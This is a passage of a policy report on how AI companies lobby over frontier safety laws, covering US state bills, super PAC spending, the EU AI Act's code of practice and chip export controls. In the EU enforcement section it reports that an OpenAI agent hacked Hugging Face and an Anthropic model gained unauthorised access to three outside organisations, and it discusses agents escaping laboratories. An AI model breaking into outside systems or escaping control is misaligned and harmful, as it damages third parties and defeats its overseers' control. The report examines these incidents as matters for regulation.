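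Nobody has published a good estimate of what complying with the frontier laws would cost. If all fifty states passed one and each cost a developer $500,000 a year in staff and filing, both generous assumptions, the total would be $25 million a year. That is 5% of revenue for a company at the $500 million threshold and 0.25% for one with revenue of $10 billion. The cost could matter to a company that has just reached the frontier, but would hardly matter to OpenAI or Google. It is much smaller with three similar laws instead of fifty different ones.

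The complaint is more convincing about AI laws in general. Legislators have introduced hundreds of AI bills, many of them on chatbots, deepfakes or hiring, and a small firm may have to read a lot of them. That burden is a reason to harmonise those laws, but companies cannot fairly use it to justify overriding three catastrophe laws that nearly match.

Lehane argues that a patchwork of state laws diverts resources from safety, especially at start-ups and small companies. Most start-ups have never trained a model above 10^26 operations, so the frontier laws do not apply to them. The argument is stronger for large developers during an emergency, when the engineers who understand an incident may have to stop investigating it to help write reports for several governments. A shared reporting form would remove most of that work.

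States can solve the problem without Congress, by copying one another's laws or by accepting a report that a company has already filed elsewhere. Bullock instead argues for federal law because Washington has far more expertise, resources and experience in writing technical rules than any state. That argument is strong, but a federal minimum would draw on all three while leaving SB 53 in force.

A federal minimum would still let states add duties. If state laws did become unmanageable, only a federal law that replaced them would stop their number from growing. Another reason to accept replacement is that Republicans like Obernolte may otherwise refuse to vote for strong federal rules. A supporter of catastrophe provisions could sensibly give up SB 53 in exchange for six-monthly audits of whether a company's precautions work, but not for a federal law that only copies SB 53.

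### Reverse federalism

OpenAI has also tried to resolve its complaint about differing state laws through the states. In an interview published in May 2026, Lehane told Politico that the company was trying to get several big states to "mirror each other" and so create a national standard without Congress, an approach he called "reverse federalism". California and New York came first, and Illinois was next.

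He modelled the plan on data privacy, where industry lobbyists had won nearly identical laws in many states while Congress passed nothing. Privacy advocates widely considered those laws too favorable to the industry, partly because they did not let people sue.

Lehane said that OpenAI had been particularly successful in shaping the California and New York laws through their governors. Nathan Calvin of Encode, the advocacy group that co-sponsored SB 53, agrees that OpenAI had influence but thinks it was harmful. He says that OpenAI worked to weaken the California law and pressed Hochul to bring New York's into line with it. A spokesperson for Newsom said it was false that any one company had engineered the governor's decisions. Lehane may be exaggerating, since lobbyists like to take credit and California rejected most of what OpenAI had asked for in its August 2025 letter. But he and Calvin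 give similar accounts of New York, which makes it more likely that lobbying accounts for some of what the RAISE Act lost.

Matching laws raise the standard in states that would otherwise have none, but lower it in states that would otherwise have gone further, as New York would have if Hochul had signed the June 2025 text unchanged. CSIS found that the strictest state proposals failed while those that mirrored industry practice became law. This is consistent with matching laws acting as a ceiling, but cautious legislators might have produced the same pattern without OpenAI's influence.

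Illinois is the best evidence that the strictest rules AI companies will support can change. Calvin had expected OpenAI to ask for a copy of the New York law without audits, and was pleasantly surprised when it endorsed a bill that required them. By July, Lehane was listing independent audits, a published framework and incident reports among the core elements that every state should adopt.

But in the same article he warned against "policy creep" beyond those elements and said that states should not manage significant national security risks or carry out highly technical reviews. A state that followed his advice could not test models itself or block a dangerous one. He would leave those tasks to federal experts, but no federal law yet requires them to do this work.

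California and New York still do not require audits. If OpenAI wants state laws to match the stricter standard, it could ask both legislatures to add an audit requirement. The California auditing bills it endorsed in September, as Lehane described them, would not add one.

Reverse federalism lets states depart from the template, while preemption would not. Massachusetts can require evaluations every four months, regardless of what OpenAI prefers. If Congress copied the template into a federal law that overrode state laws, Massachusetts would first have to persuade Congress to allow the stricter requirement.

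## Trade associations and political spending

Anthropic belonged to TechNet in early 2025, when the association asked for a moratorium on state laws about frontier models. Amodei soon opposed that kind of measure in public. Anthropic's membership was not necessarily dishonest. An association represents many companies on many subjects, and a member that disagrees with one position may stay because it values the association's work on tax or copyright.

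It is even harder to tell whose view election spending represents, because the money may come from a company, one of its executives or its staff, and the three sometimes fund opposing sides.

### The associations and their members

Five associations have done much of the industry's arguing about catastrophe provisions. (Chipmakers also have their own, the Semiconductor Industry Association.)

| Association | Some members in 2025 | What it asked for | What members did in their own names |
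|---|---|---|---|
| TechNet | Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta | Opposed SB 53 unless amended | Anthropic endorsed SB 53 |
| Chamber of Progress | Amazon, Google | Opposed SB 53 outright | Google registered no position |
| NetChoice | Amazon, Google, Meta | A veto of SB 1047, whose harms it called theoretical | All three had promised to test for such harms |
| Computer & Communications Industry Association | Amazon, Google, Meta | Opposed SB 53 unless amended | Google and Meta registered no position |
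| Information Technology Industry Council (ITI) | Google, Microsoft | A federal law that overrides state AI laws | Microsoft did not mention preemption in its 2025 comments to the White House |

Only Anthropic clearly contradicted its association, by endorsing a bill that TechNet opposed. The Chamber of Progress is unusual because it says its corporate partners have no vote or veto over its positions. In principle, it could take a position that none of its funders holds, although a funder that objected strongly could stop paying.

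A company that disagrees with its trade association's letter to a committee can easily say so by writing to the same committee. If it stays silent while the association opposes a catastrophe provision, it has at least decided that the letter is not worth correcting, but this is far from proof that it asked for the letter.

### A trip to Austin

Associations also arrange for legislators' staff to meet companies. In May 2026 a non-profit arm of ITI flew a dozen congressional aides to Austin for three days of site visits and meetings with executives of companies such as Nvidia, Google and Dell (Shaw, 2026, *Staffers Drafting Federal AI Bill Took Industry-Funded Trip to Visit Tech Giants*). The aides included senior lawyers for the House subcommittee that oversees AI and the legislative directors of two Democrats who co-chair their party's AI task force. Four days after the trip ended, Representatives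 Obernolte and Trahan released the Great American AI Act, which ITI praised.

The timing is weak evidence that the trip shaped the bill, because 269 pages could not have been written in four days and Obernolte had been discussing preemption in public since February 2025. The draft also required audits every six months, while Shaw writes that ITI and its members had lobbied for voluntary standards. ITI's chief executive said he looked forward to advancing "preemptive federal AI legislation", which suggests that ITI valued preemption most. The companies more likely benefited from the trip by gaining access to people who would advise on the next version.

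### What lobbying disclosures leave out

Companies that lobby the federal government must report their spending every quarter. Each report gives a total and lists the subjects and bills the lobbyists worked on, but does not break the total down by subject or bill.

Suppose a company reports $4 million for the year and lists 40 bills, including the FRONTIER Act. Dividing the total equally would assign $100,000 to that bill. If the lobbyists spent half their time on it, the true figure would be $2 million, but the report would look the same.

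Lobbying totals are also a poor way to compare companies. Amazon, Google and Meta lobby on competition law, privacy, taxes and children's safety, so a large total from one of them may have almost nothing to do with AI catastrophe rules. Federal reports also don't have to cover advertising aimed at the public or lobbying of state legislatures, including those in California, New York and Illinois that wrote the three frontier AI laws.

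### Who pays: the company, the executive or the staff

A super PAC must name its donors, who may be corporations or individuals. Non-profits known as 501(c)(4)s, after a section of the tax code, may also campaign but do not have to name their donors. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, used federal filings from January 2025 to June 2026 to separate executives' donations from employees'. The table combines Mission Local's figures with the companies' own payments.

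| Source of money | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| The company | None to super PACs or candidates, by its own account in June 2026 | At least $40 million to the non-profit Public First Action by October 2026 |
| An executive | $25 million from Greg Brockman and his wife Anna to Leading the Future | $1 million from Dario Amodei to the super PAC Public First |
| Employees | $86,000 to Alex Bores's campaign, and $405,000 to groups backing him | $254,000 to Bores's campaign, and $2.2 million to Public First |

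At Anthropic all three sources favoured the same side, but at OpenAI the employees in the table gave to the candidate their president's money was helping to defeat. Their donations totalled about a fiftieth of the Brockmans' gift and came from fewer than twenty people, who may not be typical of the staff.

Google DeepMind's employees gave at least $320,000 in federal races, but $250,000 of that was one engineer's gift to Public First. This giving does not show Google's position, or even the laboratory's.

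### Leading the Future

Leading the Future is the largest of the AI super PAC networks. Fortune (2025) reported that it launched in August 2025 with $100 million in backing from Brockman and Andreessen Horowitz. By April 2026, the network said it had raised more than $140 million, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). It advocates light regulation and one national set of AI rules. It has a Republican arm, American Mission; a Democratic arm, Think Big; and an affiliated non-profit, Build American AI.

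Andreessen Horowitz and its two founders gave a combined $50 million. Axios' *The AI influence network's power players* (2026) lists other donors, including Palantir co-founder Joe Lonsdale, investor Ron Conway and the start-up Perplexity. The Brockmans had promised $50 million, but at the end of September 2026 the *New York Times* reported that they would not give the second half (Yildirim, 2026, *OpenAI President Reportedly Pulls Support From Controversial AI Super PAC*). Brockman told staff that the super PAC had become "so much of a distraction" (Stan, 2026, *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation*), which does not imply that he had changed his mind about the group's aims.

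In May 2026 the Campaign Legal Center, a group that works for stricter campaign finance rules, alleged in a complaint to the Federal Election Commission that American Mission and Think Big had used shell companies to hide payments (Campaign Legal Center's *AI Industry-Funded Super PACs Unlawfully Evaded Transparency Rules, CLC Alleges* (2026)). The allegation comes from an opponent of such spending and is not a finding by the commission.

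### Anthropic's gifts to Public First Action

Former congressmen Brad Carson, a Democrat, and Chris Stewart, a Republican, lead Public First Action, which campaigns for AI safeguards and has three affiliated super PACs. Anthropic announced its first $20 million gift to the group on 12 February 2026. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Pledges $20 Million to Candidates Who Favor AI Safety* (2026) presented the gift as support for candidates, but *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic has stipulated that the group may not use the company's money on elections.

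That condition restricts the group less than it appears to. Carson says the group had raised $30 million elsewhere before Anthropic gave anything. A group with $30 million of unrestricted money and $20 million reserved for policy work can use the $20 million for policy and save the rest for elections. In the second quarter of 2026, Public First Action gave nearly $10 million to the super PAC that was backing Bores, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026). Even if none of that money came from Anthropic, Anthropic's donation could have made it easier for the group to give it.

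The group's work outside elections includes a $15 million project, announced in July, to build support for AI safeguards among conservatives (Baeza Garcia (2026), in *AI watchdog Public First Action launches $15 million conservative AI project*).

Anthropic funded Public First Action, which opposes federal preemption of state laws. But the draft bill that Anthropic was showing to Congress in October 2026 would have overridden some state laws, so the company's own lobbying partly conflicted with the group's position.

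### Meta's committees and the overall total

Meta funds its committees in its own name, so the spending is easier to attribute to it. It put $45 million into the American Technology Excellence Project, a super PAC meant to fight state AI bills it considers onerous. Axios also lists $65 million for two other committees, one for each party. *Zuckerberg's $65M Political Power Play Takes A Turn* (Anastasakos, 2026) reports that Meta took back $25 million of its $65 million in October 2026, weeks before the midterm elections. These committees oppose state AI regulation in general, so the sums do not show how much Meta would spend to stop a catastrophe provision.

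On 29 September 2026 the Campaign Legal Center counted more than $180 million in gifts from AI developers, executives and investors to super PACs and non-profits before the midterms (*The AI Industry’s Influence Operation*, 2026). This total combines money from opposing sides, including Anthropic's for safeguards and Andreessen Horowitz's for lighter rules. It also measures what donors gave, which is much more than the groups spent on candidates for Congress. A tracker run by the writer Molly White put that spending at $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats.

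The Campaign Legal Center also names OpenAI as a donor, although OpenAI denies donating to any super PAC in *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy* (2026). The simplest explanation is that the center attributed Brockman's personal gift to his company too, since it lists him and OpenAI in the same sentence.

### Alex Bores and the threat to legislators

Bores, who sponsored the RAISE Act in the New York Assembly, ran in the Democratic primary for a Manhattan congressional seat on 23 June 2026. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him and Public First spent about $15 million for him, according to Stan's *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (2026). Sledge puts the two networks' combined spending at $21.3 million, which would make Public First's share about $13 million. By either count, the networks spent more supporting Bores than opposing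 him, but he lost to Micah Lasher, another Assembly member (CBS News' *Assemblyman Micah Lasher wins crowded Democratic House primary in NY-12* (2026)).

Lasher had also supported the RAISE Act. Six days before the primary, Carson told the Associated Press, "We win either way" (Brown, Izaguirre and Riccardi, 2026, *A New York House primary has become an AI industry family feud*). The district's vote on a future catastrophe provision will therefore probably be much the same as it would have been under Bores, though Bores would have brought unusual knowledge of the subject to Congress.

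It is unclear whether the attacks caused the candidate's defeat. The race was crowded, and the spending in his favor may have hurt him, because his rivals used it to call him a pawn in a fight between OpenAI and Anthropic.

Bores warned that the spending would deter other legislators from regulating AI. It could do so if they believed that sponsoring a bill might bring an $8 million campaign against them, regardless of what decided this race. But legislators also saw that a sponsor under attack could attract even more money in support. That support came largely from groups that Anthropic and its employees help to fund, so a sponsor could not count on it for a bill that Anthropic also disliked, such as one that stopped all frontier training.

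Legislators' later actions are only weak evidence of whether the threat deterred them. Obernolte and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act a month after the primary, so the threat did not stop everyone, but both had already committed to the subject. Deterrence would mostly affect legislators considering their first AI bill, and there is no record of bills they decide not to introduce. A better test would compare the number of new sponsors in 2027 from seats where a primary challenge is plausible with the number from seats where it is not.

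The general election probably made the threat from super PACs less frightening. According to Sledge, only 5% of the AI networks' direct spending had gone to contested general election races by late October. Their largest spending on such a race was in South Carolina, where committees linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million supporting a Republican Senate candidate, who lost. Voters rejected data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures the same night, so the industry's unpopularity may explain the result better than anything the super PACs did.

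Leading the Future put most of its general election money into safe seats. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) describes how cryptocurrency super PACs give to candidates who were going to win anyway, which rewards friends and makes the committee's record look better. Such spending changes few results, though it may still make the members who receive it grateful and more willing to listen.

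### The president of OpenAI and the group he funded

OpenAI president Greg Brockman signed the White House Accord for the company on 29 September 2026, agreeing to work with independent auditors. Three weeks later, Reuters reported that Leading the Future, a political group he funds, was spending millions of dollars in at least 48 congressional races and opposed regulations that "unduly constrain or delay AI development" (Rozen, 2026, *OpenAI president urges AI safeguards as group he funds opposes regulation*). Charlie Blaettler of Guardrails Alliance, a rival political group, accused industry leaders of paying "lip service to regulation" because they knew what the public wanted.

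OpenAI said the Brockmans gave in a personal capacity. Brockman's spokesperson declined to comment, but Brockman wrote in 2025 that being in favour of AI "does not mean being anti-regulation". Leading the Future's spokesperson, Jesse Hunt, did not address the donation and said the group wanted members of Congress who would advance a strong and responsible national framework.

The contradiction is smaller than it appears. Andy Barr of Kentucky, one of the candidates Rozen names, supports federal preemption, as does OpenAI if a federal standard replaces the state laws. Two others oppose "heavy-handed" regulation, but that position does not necessarily rule out an audit. Brockman also made his gift well before he signed the Accord, and he had reportedly cancelled the rest by the time of the article.

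The campaign against Bores is harder to excuse. By the summer of 2026, OpenAI was promoting the RAISE Act as a model for other states, while Leading the Future, a group its president had helped fund, was spending millions to keep the law's sponsor out of Congress. The group had opposed Bores's original bill, but it accepted the amended one and later endorsed the Act, so it may have objected to the stricter text he first wanted. That would make its position more consistent, but it would also mean the group was punishing a legislator for proposing more than the industry would accept.

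The donor did pay personally, but calling the gift purely personal leaves out OpenAI's involvement in how the group began. Transformer's *OpenAI isn’t being consistently candid about Leading the Future* reports that OpenAI's Chris Lehane advised on setting up Leading the Future. OpenAI confirms that the group's founders consulted him and says he has no current role. In May 2026 Nathan Leamer, who runs Build American AI, told Transformer that OpenAI was one of his four funders and that the corporate funders "all have a say". OpenAI and Leading the Future both deny that the company gave any money.

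Leamer may have been using "OpenAI" loosely to mean Brockman. Outsiders can check the denial for the super PAC, because it has to name its donors, but for Build American AI they must rely on the parties' word. The Tech Oversight Project, a campaign group, goes further and says Leading the Future was Lehane's idea. Public evidence supports the claim that a senior OpenAI official helped create the network, but it does not establish that OpenAI directs it.

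Since then the network has moved closer to OpenAI's positions. In 2025 it ran a $10 million campaign for federal preemption. In 2026 Build American AI endorsed the Illinois audit bill, SB 315, shortly after OpenAI did, but only after the bill had passed. The American Innovators Network, which Andreessen Horowitz backs, opposed it. This put OpenAI and Andreessen Horowitz, one of its investors, on opposite sides of an audit requirement, while people at both companies gave money to Leading the Future.

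Stan (2026), in *AI lobbying is not about the rules. It is about the venue*, argues that OpenAI's seemingly inconsistent positions all reflect its wish to help write the rules, whoever passes them. That is probably true, but it would be true of almost any company and does not predict whether the rules will be strict.

Employees had more visible influence on Brockman than outside critics did. They pressed Lehane about the super PAC at a tense meeting in May, and on 1 June OpenAI published a statement distancing itself from the group. *How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down* (Lovely, 2026) attributes Brockman's retreat in September to employee pressure, based on internal messages.

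### Subpoenas to non-profit groups

OpenAI has also put direct pressure on organisations that argue for stricter rules. In 2025, as part of its legal fight with Elon Musk, it served subpoenas on several non-profit groups that had criticised it, including Encode, which co-sponsored SB 53, and the Midas Project. In October, Encode's general counsel, Nathan Calvin, wrote that a sheriff's deputy had come to his home with a demand for documents, including his private messages about SB 53.

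Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied that Encode had filed a brief on Musk's side of the lawsuit, and that OpenAI wanted to know who was funding Encode and whether Musk was involved. Calvin said Musk was not a funder.

Kwon's explanation accounts for the questions about money, but it is much less convincing as a reason to ask for messages about a state bill that had little obvious bearing on whether OpenAI could restructure itself. The demand reached Calvin in August, while the legislature was still considering SB 53, and it did not stop the bill. But a small group has to pay a lawyer even to defeat a subpoena, and people who write to such a group about the next bill may now wonder whether others will read their messages.

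## The European Union's rules for general-purpose models

All the American laws enacted so far let developers decide whether to release a model. The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, allows the European Commission, the EU's executive, to order a developer to reduce a model's risks or take it off the European market. The Commission has been able to use this power since 2 August 2026. Most of the companies that argued over SB 1047 and SB 53 also sell in Europe, so their conduct there shows how they respond to a regulator with much stronger powers.

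### What the Act requires

Much of the AI Act concerns "high-risk" uses, such as software that screens job applicants. A separate chapter covers general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks, and its strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model carries this risk if its developer trained it with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, which partly addresses Governor Newsom's complaint that a small model might be just as dangerous as a large one. A developer whose model exceeds the threshold may argue that the model is safe enough to exempt.

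The developer must notify the Commission that it is building such a model, and must then:

- evaluate the model, including by attacking it to find weaknesses;
- assess and reduce its systemic risks;
- record serious incidents and report them without undue delay;
- protect the model and the computers that hold it against theft and attack.

The risks include chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents, cyberattacks and loss of control, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). They also include harmful manipulation and threats to fundamental rights, which can occur without a catastrophe.

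These duties are very general, so the Commission appointed independent experts to write a code of practice with the details. In a statement that the Future of Life Institute reproduces, the experts who led the safety work call the code a voluntary tool for complying with the Act. A company that signs can rely on the code to show that it obeys the law. A company that does not sign must show compliance "through other means", according to the Commission's *General FAQ*.

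Under the code's safety chapter, a developer writes a safety framework, sets its own levels of acceptable risk and does not release a model that exceeds them. A company can set these levels high, as it can under the Seoul promise, but in Europe officials can question its judgement and demand evidence for it.

| | AI Act and code | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Computing threshold | 10^25 operations | 10^26 operations |
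| Outside evaluation before release | Yes, with exceptions | Not required |
| Theft of model weights | Report within 5 days | Report only if death or injury results |
| Official order to fix or withdraw a model | Yes | No |
| Maximum fine | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation |

For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the European maximum is €600 million.

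### OpenAI's 2022 paper

EU rules on access to documents let journalists request the Commission's records of its meetings with companies. Perrigo (2023) used these rules for *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation*, obtaining a seven-page paper that OpenAI had sent to officials in September 2022 and notes of meetings in June 2022 and March 2023.

In 2022 the draft Act had no systemic-risk category. Officials were considering whether to treat general-purpose models as high-risk in themselves, which would have required transparency, traceability and human oversight. OpenAI replied that GPT-3 was not a high-risk system, although customers could use it in high-risk ways. Google and Microsoft likewise wanted the strictest duties to fall on companies that used a model for risky purposes rather than on its developers.

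OpenAI also asked officials to drop an amendment that would have classed a model as high-risk if people could mistake its output for human work. It wanted exemptions for tasks such as drafting job descriptions, and permission to update a model for safety reasons without waiting for a lengthy official assessment. The last request could have made models safer, since a slow assessment would delay safety fixes.

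The text that the European Parliament approved in June 2023 left out the amendment and no longer treated general-purpose models as inherently high-risk. "They got what they asked for," Sarah Chander of the campaign group European Digital Rights told Perrigo. However, other companies had also asked, and OpenAI said that policymakers had requested its comments. Parliament still had to negotiate with the member states, so the article is wrong to call this text the final law.

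The paper is only indirect evidence about catastrophe provisions, because the high-risk duties were aimed at unfair hiring and marking, not at pandemics. But OpenAI was resisting legal duties on model developers, the only companies that can test a model for weapons knowledge before anyone else has the model. An anonymous Commission official recalled that at the June 2022 meeting OpenAI "did not tell us what good regulation should look like". In May 2023, the month he called for licensing before the US Senate, Altman told reporters in London that OpenAI might stop operating in Europe if it could not comply with the Act, but he soon withdrew the threat.

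### The push for codes of conduct

In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy tried to remove the binding duties on general-purpose models. Their joint paper proposed that developers follow codes of conduct instead, with no penalties at first. The developers Mistral, in France, and Aleph Alpha, in Germany, had been pressing for lighter rules. Cédric O, a former French digital minister, was advising Mistral.

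The companies and governments argued that the law should regulate uses of AI, not the models themselves, and that binding duties would hold back young European firms trying to catch up with American ones. The first argument is weak when applied to catastrophes, because a hospital that buys a chatbot cannot tell whether the underlying model would help someone make a pathogen, and it cannot stop thieves from copying the weights. The second argument is more reasonable, and the agreement negotiators reached in December 2023 partly addressed it by reserving the strictest duties for models above the computing threshold.

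The three governments failed to make the duties voluntary, but the code of practice kept part of their idea by letting companies help write the detailed terms. It is unclear how far the two developers persuaded their governments, which had their own reasons to want national AI champions. Both developers later signed the code.

### How the code changed between drafts

Nearly a thousand people and organisations took part in drafting the code between autumn 2024 and July 2025. Model developers also had separate workshops with the experts in charge, and groups that monitor lobbying complained about this access.

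The third draft, which the European Commission (2025) released in March, contained 16 commitments for models with systemic risk. The final version had ten, but the drafters had merged several, so the lower number alone does not show that the commitments were weakened. More importantly, the third draft dropped "key performance indicators", which an outsider could have used to judge whether a company was keeping a commitment. The drafters wrote that they had sharpened the reporting commitments instead. Developers had criticised the earlier drafts as too prescriptive, so they probably welcomed the change, but the drafters did not say who had asked for it.

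The first draft had also named the use of AI to automate AI research as a systemic risk. The final code names only four such risks: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. It treats automated research as a capability that developers should consider when they look for risks. By late 2026 Amodei wanted a waiting period because of this danger, so the earlier wording would have been useful. Again, it is not clear who wanted the change.

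Industry clearly asked for less outside evaluation and mostly didn't get it. The European arm of the Computer & Communications Industry Association complained in March 2025 that the third draft of the code still included burdensome external risk assessments. The final code kept them, but a developer can skip the outside evaluator if its model is at least as safe as one already assessed, or if the developer searches early and finds nobody qualified. The second exception could matter a good deal while there are few qualified evaluators.

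### Who signed, and why

Some 26 companies were among the first to sign, according to Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025). The European Commission's list later named 21, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI, with xAI listed separately because it signed only the safety chapter. The list does not include Nvidia or the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba. The total overstates support for the safety chapter, because many of the signatories are small firms with no model that poses systemic risk.

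The main developers explained their decisions publicly in July 2025.

| Company | Decision | Stated reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Signed | The code matched its own principles of transparency, safety and accountability |
| OpenAI | Signed | Part of its plans to expand in Europe; it also wanted simpler rules |
| Google | Signed | Hoped to give Europeans good AI tools, but worried about copyright, slow approvals and trade secrets |
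| xAI | Safety chapter only | Supported the safety rules but considered the copyright rules an overreach |
| Meta | Refused | The code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act |

xAI's decision is the most informative, because it separated the catastrophe provisions from everything else and accepted them. Google's complaints were also mostly about other matters. Meta's objection was too general to show which safety measures, if any, it disliked. Its refusal did not free it from the Act, so Meta still has to evaluate its most capable models and report serious incidents.

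Companies also had practical reasons to sign. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* that signatories could expect less scrutiny and smaller fines. The US government accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign. Meta's refusal shows that this was an exaggeration, but a company facing a binding law may well sign a code it would not have proposed.

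### The campaign for delay

In early July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, ASML and Mistral, asked the Commission for a two-year delay to the Act's duties on general-purpose models and high-risk systems. The Commission refused, and Mistral announced that month that it would sign the code.

On 19 November 2025 the Commission nevertheless proposed a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus on AI. Parliament and the member states reached a provisional agreement on 7 May 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's timeline, and the package entered into force on 27 July. It postponed the rules for many high-risk systems from August 2026 to December 2027, and for AI built into regulated products to August 2028.

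The package did not postpone the duties on general-purpose models. The law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) confirms that enforcement still began on 2 August, although developers have until August 2027 to make models released before August 2025 comply. The package also gave the Commission's AI Office sole responsibility for systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, as CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force* explains. An assistant that OpenAI builds on an OpenAI model therefore has one European supervisor instead of several national ones.

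The campaign won a long delay for high-risk systems such as hiring software, but none for frontier models. The delay could still slightly affect catastrophe risk, because the high-risk category includes AI that controls safety in power and water networks.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The AI Office can demand information, test a model, require its developer to reduce the risks, impose fines and have the model withdrawn or recalled. The European Commission prefers to start with private talks with developers ("technical compliance dialogues") and to use these powers when talks are not enough.

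The AI Office has few people for either task. In July, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reported that the unit that evaluates models had 36 staff. Agence Europe reported that 40 of the office's 140 staff worked on AI safety. The office therefore depends heavily on what companies tell it.

The office sent its first formal requests on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported that the office asked some of the most advanced developers about protection against theft, access for outside evaluators and the monitoring of released models. A company that ignores a first request receives a second, and risks a fine if it ignores that too.

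The requests became more urgent in the summer, when an OpenAI agent hacked Hugging Face and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), citing Euronews, reports that both companies voluntarily gave the AI Office documents, but that the office judged these insufficient and sent formal requests. On 11 September a Commission spokesman said that providers should "get their house in order" and that the Commission could recall models in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

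*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in November the Commission asked both companies how many incidents had occurred, how they had changed their safety practices, and whether new models were becoming harder to monitor. An open letter from European advocacy groups and researchers urged the Commission to follow up with evaluations, fines and removal from the market if necessary. The signatories also pointed out that the most demanding duties depend on companies' own declarations, and wanted the EU to be able to check claims about computing power and test results.

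The hardest legal question is whether the Act covers these incidents. It exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and some lawyers told reporters that this exemption covers such tests. But the Act also calls for developers to assess systemic risks before release, and the Commission's guidelines treat a model's life cycle as beginning with its main training run. If the lawyers are right, the EU can recall a product but may have little power over an agent that escapes from a laboratory. California's law is much weaker, but it does require summaries of the risks from models in internal use.

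### Signing in Brussels, objecting in Sacramento

Companies have accepted duties in Europe that they resisted in American states. OpenAI opposed SB 1047 in 2024 and a year later signed the European code, which includes outside evaluation. Anthropic asked California for 15 days instead of 72 hours to report an incident, but the European code, which it also signed, allows only two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. The companies' promise to carry out these duties weakens any claim that such duties are unworkable.

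The companies' signatures do not show that they would have supported the Act. They signed the code when the Act was already law, a year before anyone could enforce it, and without the code they would have had to prove compliance without a guide. OpenAI also said it objected to SB 1047 because a state should not regulate national security risks, which is consistent with accepting rules that cover the whole EU. The Massachusetts proposal would require evaluations every four months, which is more than the code requires, so Google can consistently sign the code and oppose the proposal.

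The size of the European market probably explains part of the difference. A company that left would give up customers in 27 countries, and Altman's threat to leave lasted only days. A company would give up less by withholding a particular model, however, and the Commission declined in September to say which versions were available in the EU.

The dispute over testing will reveal more about the companies' positions than their signatures did. OpenAI has asked Congress to make developers report break-ins by models still under evaluation, and Amodei wants governments to be able to block internal training. Constantin attributes the argument about the research exemption to lawyers, not to either company. If OpenAI or Anthropic adopts that argument, it will be opposing EU oversight of the kind it has requested from the US government.

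## Chip export controls

State and European AI laws apply to companies that train powerful models, while export controls apply to the chips those companies need. Export controls ban the sale of certain goods to certain countries or buyers, or require a licence for it. Since October 2022, the US government has used them to keep the most advanced AI chips out of China. Nvidia, which designs most of those chips, repeatedly opposed tighter controls until late 2026. Anthropic has supported stricter controls, and Microsoft has backed one important bill to tighten them.

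### Why chips might matter for catastrophes

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim, Belfield et al., 2024) explains why a government might regulate chips rather than data or algorithms. Anyone can copy an algorithm for free, but a data centre with thousands of chips is hard to hide, sellers can refuse buyers, officials can count the chips shipped, and only a few companies can make the most advanced ones.

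An H100, the Nvidia chip behind many of the leading models of 2024, can perform about 10^15 operations a second in theory and perhaps 40% of that in training. At that lower rate, a training run of 10^26 operations, the threshold in the three state laws, takes about 2.9 million chip-days, or 32,000 chips running for 90 days. A developer with 3,000 chips would need more than two and a half years. If fewer companies can build such models, fewer might build one carelessly, and governments have fewer parties to bring into a safety agreement.

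This reasoning has limits. The controls don't restrict American developers, who can buy as many chips as they can pay for. Methods also improve, so training a model of the same ability takes fewer chips each year. The controls therefore delay a determined buyer more than they stop one. And anyone who gets a model's weights, whether by theft or because the developer published them, needs far fewer chips to run the model than it took to train it.

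A rival view holds that the controls mainly serve economic and military competition and have little to do with catastrophes. The record gives this view considerable support. When the Commerce Department introduced the controls in 2022, it wrote mostly about China's military and human rights abuses, and President Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, wanted "as large of a lead as possible" in such technologies. Senator Tim Scott, the Republican chair of the Banking Committee, opened a Senate hearing on 3 December 2026 by describing a race "to control machine intelligence" that he said America had to win (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Senator Elizabeth Warren, the committee's senior Democrat, warned of the Chinese military using American AI.

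An export control can reduce the risk of catastrophe whatever the government's motive, but the motive helps predict when the government will relax it. A government that fears a dangerous model should not sell exemptions, while one that wants an economic advantage may well sell them for a good price. A race between the two countries could also raise the risk if it leads both to hurry and makes a safety agreement harder to reach.

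### The diffusion rule

On 13 January 2025, a week before it left office, the Biden administration published the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, which extended chip export controls to most of the world. The United States and 18 allies could buy chips almost freely. China, Russia and other countries under American arms embargoes remained barred from buying them. Every other country could import the equivalent of about 50,000 H100s by the end of 2027, with larger allowances for approved data centres.

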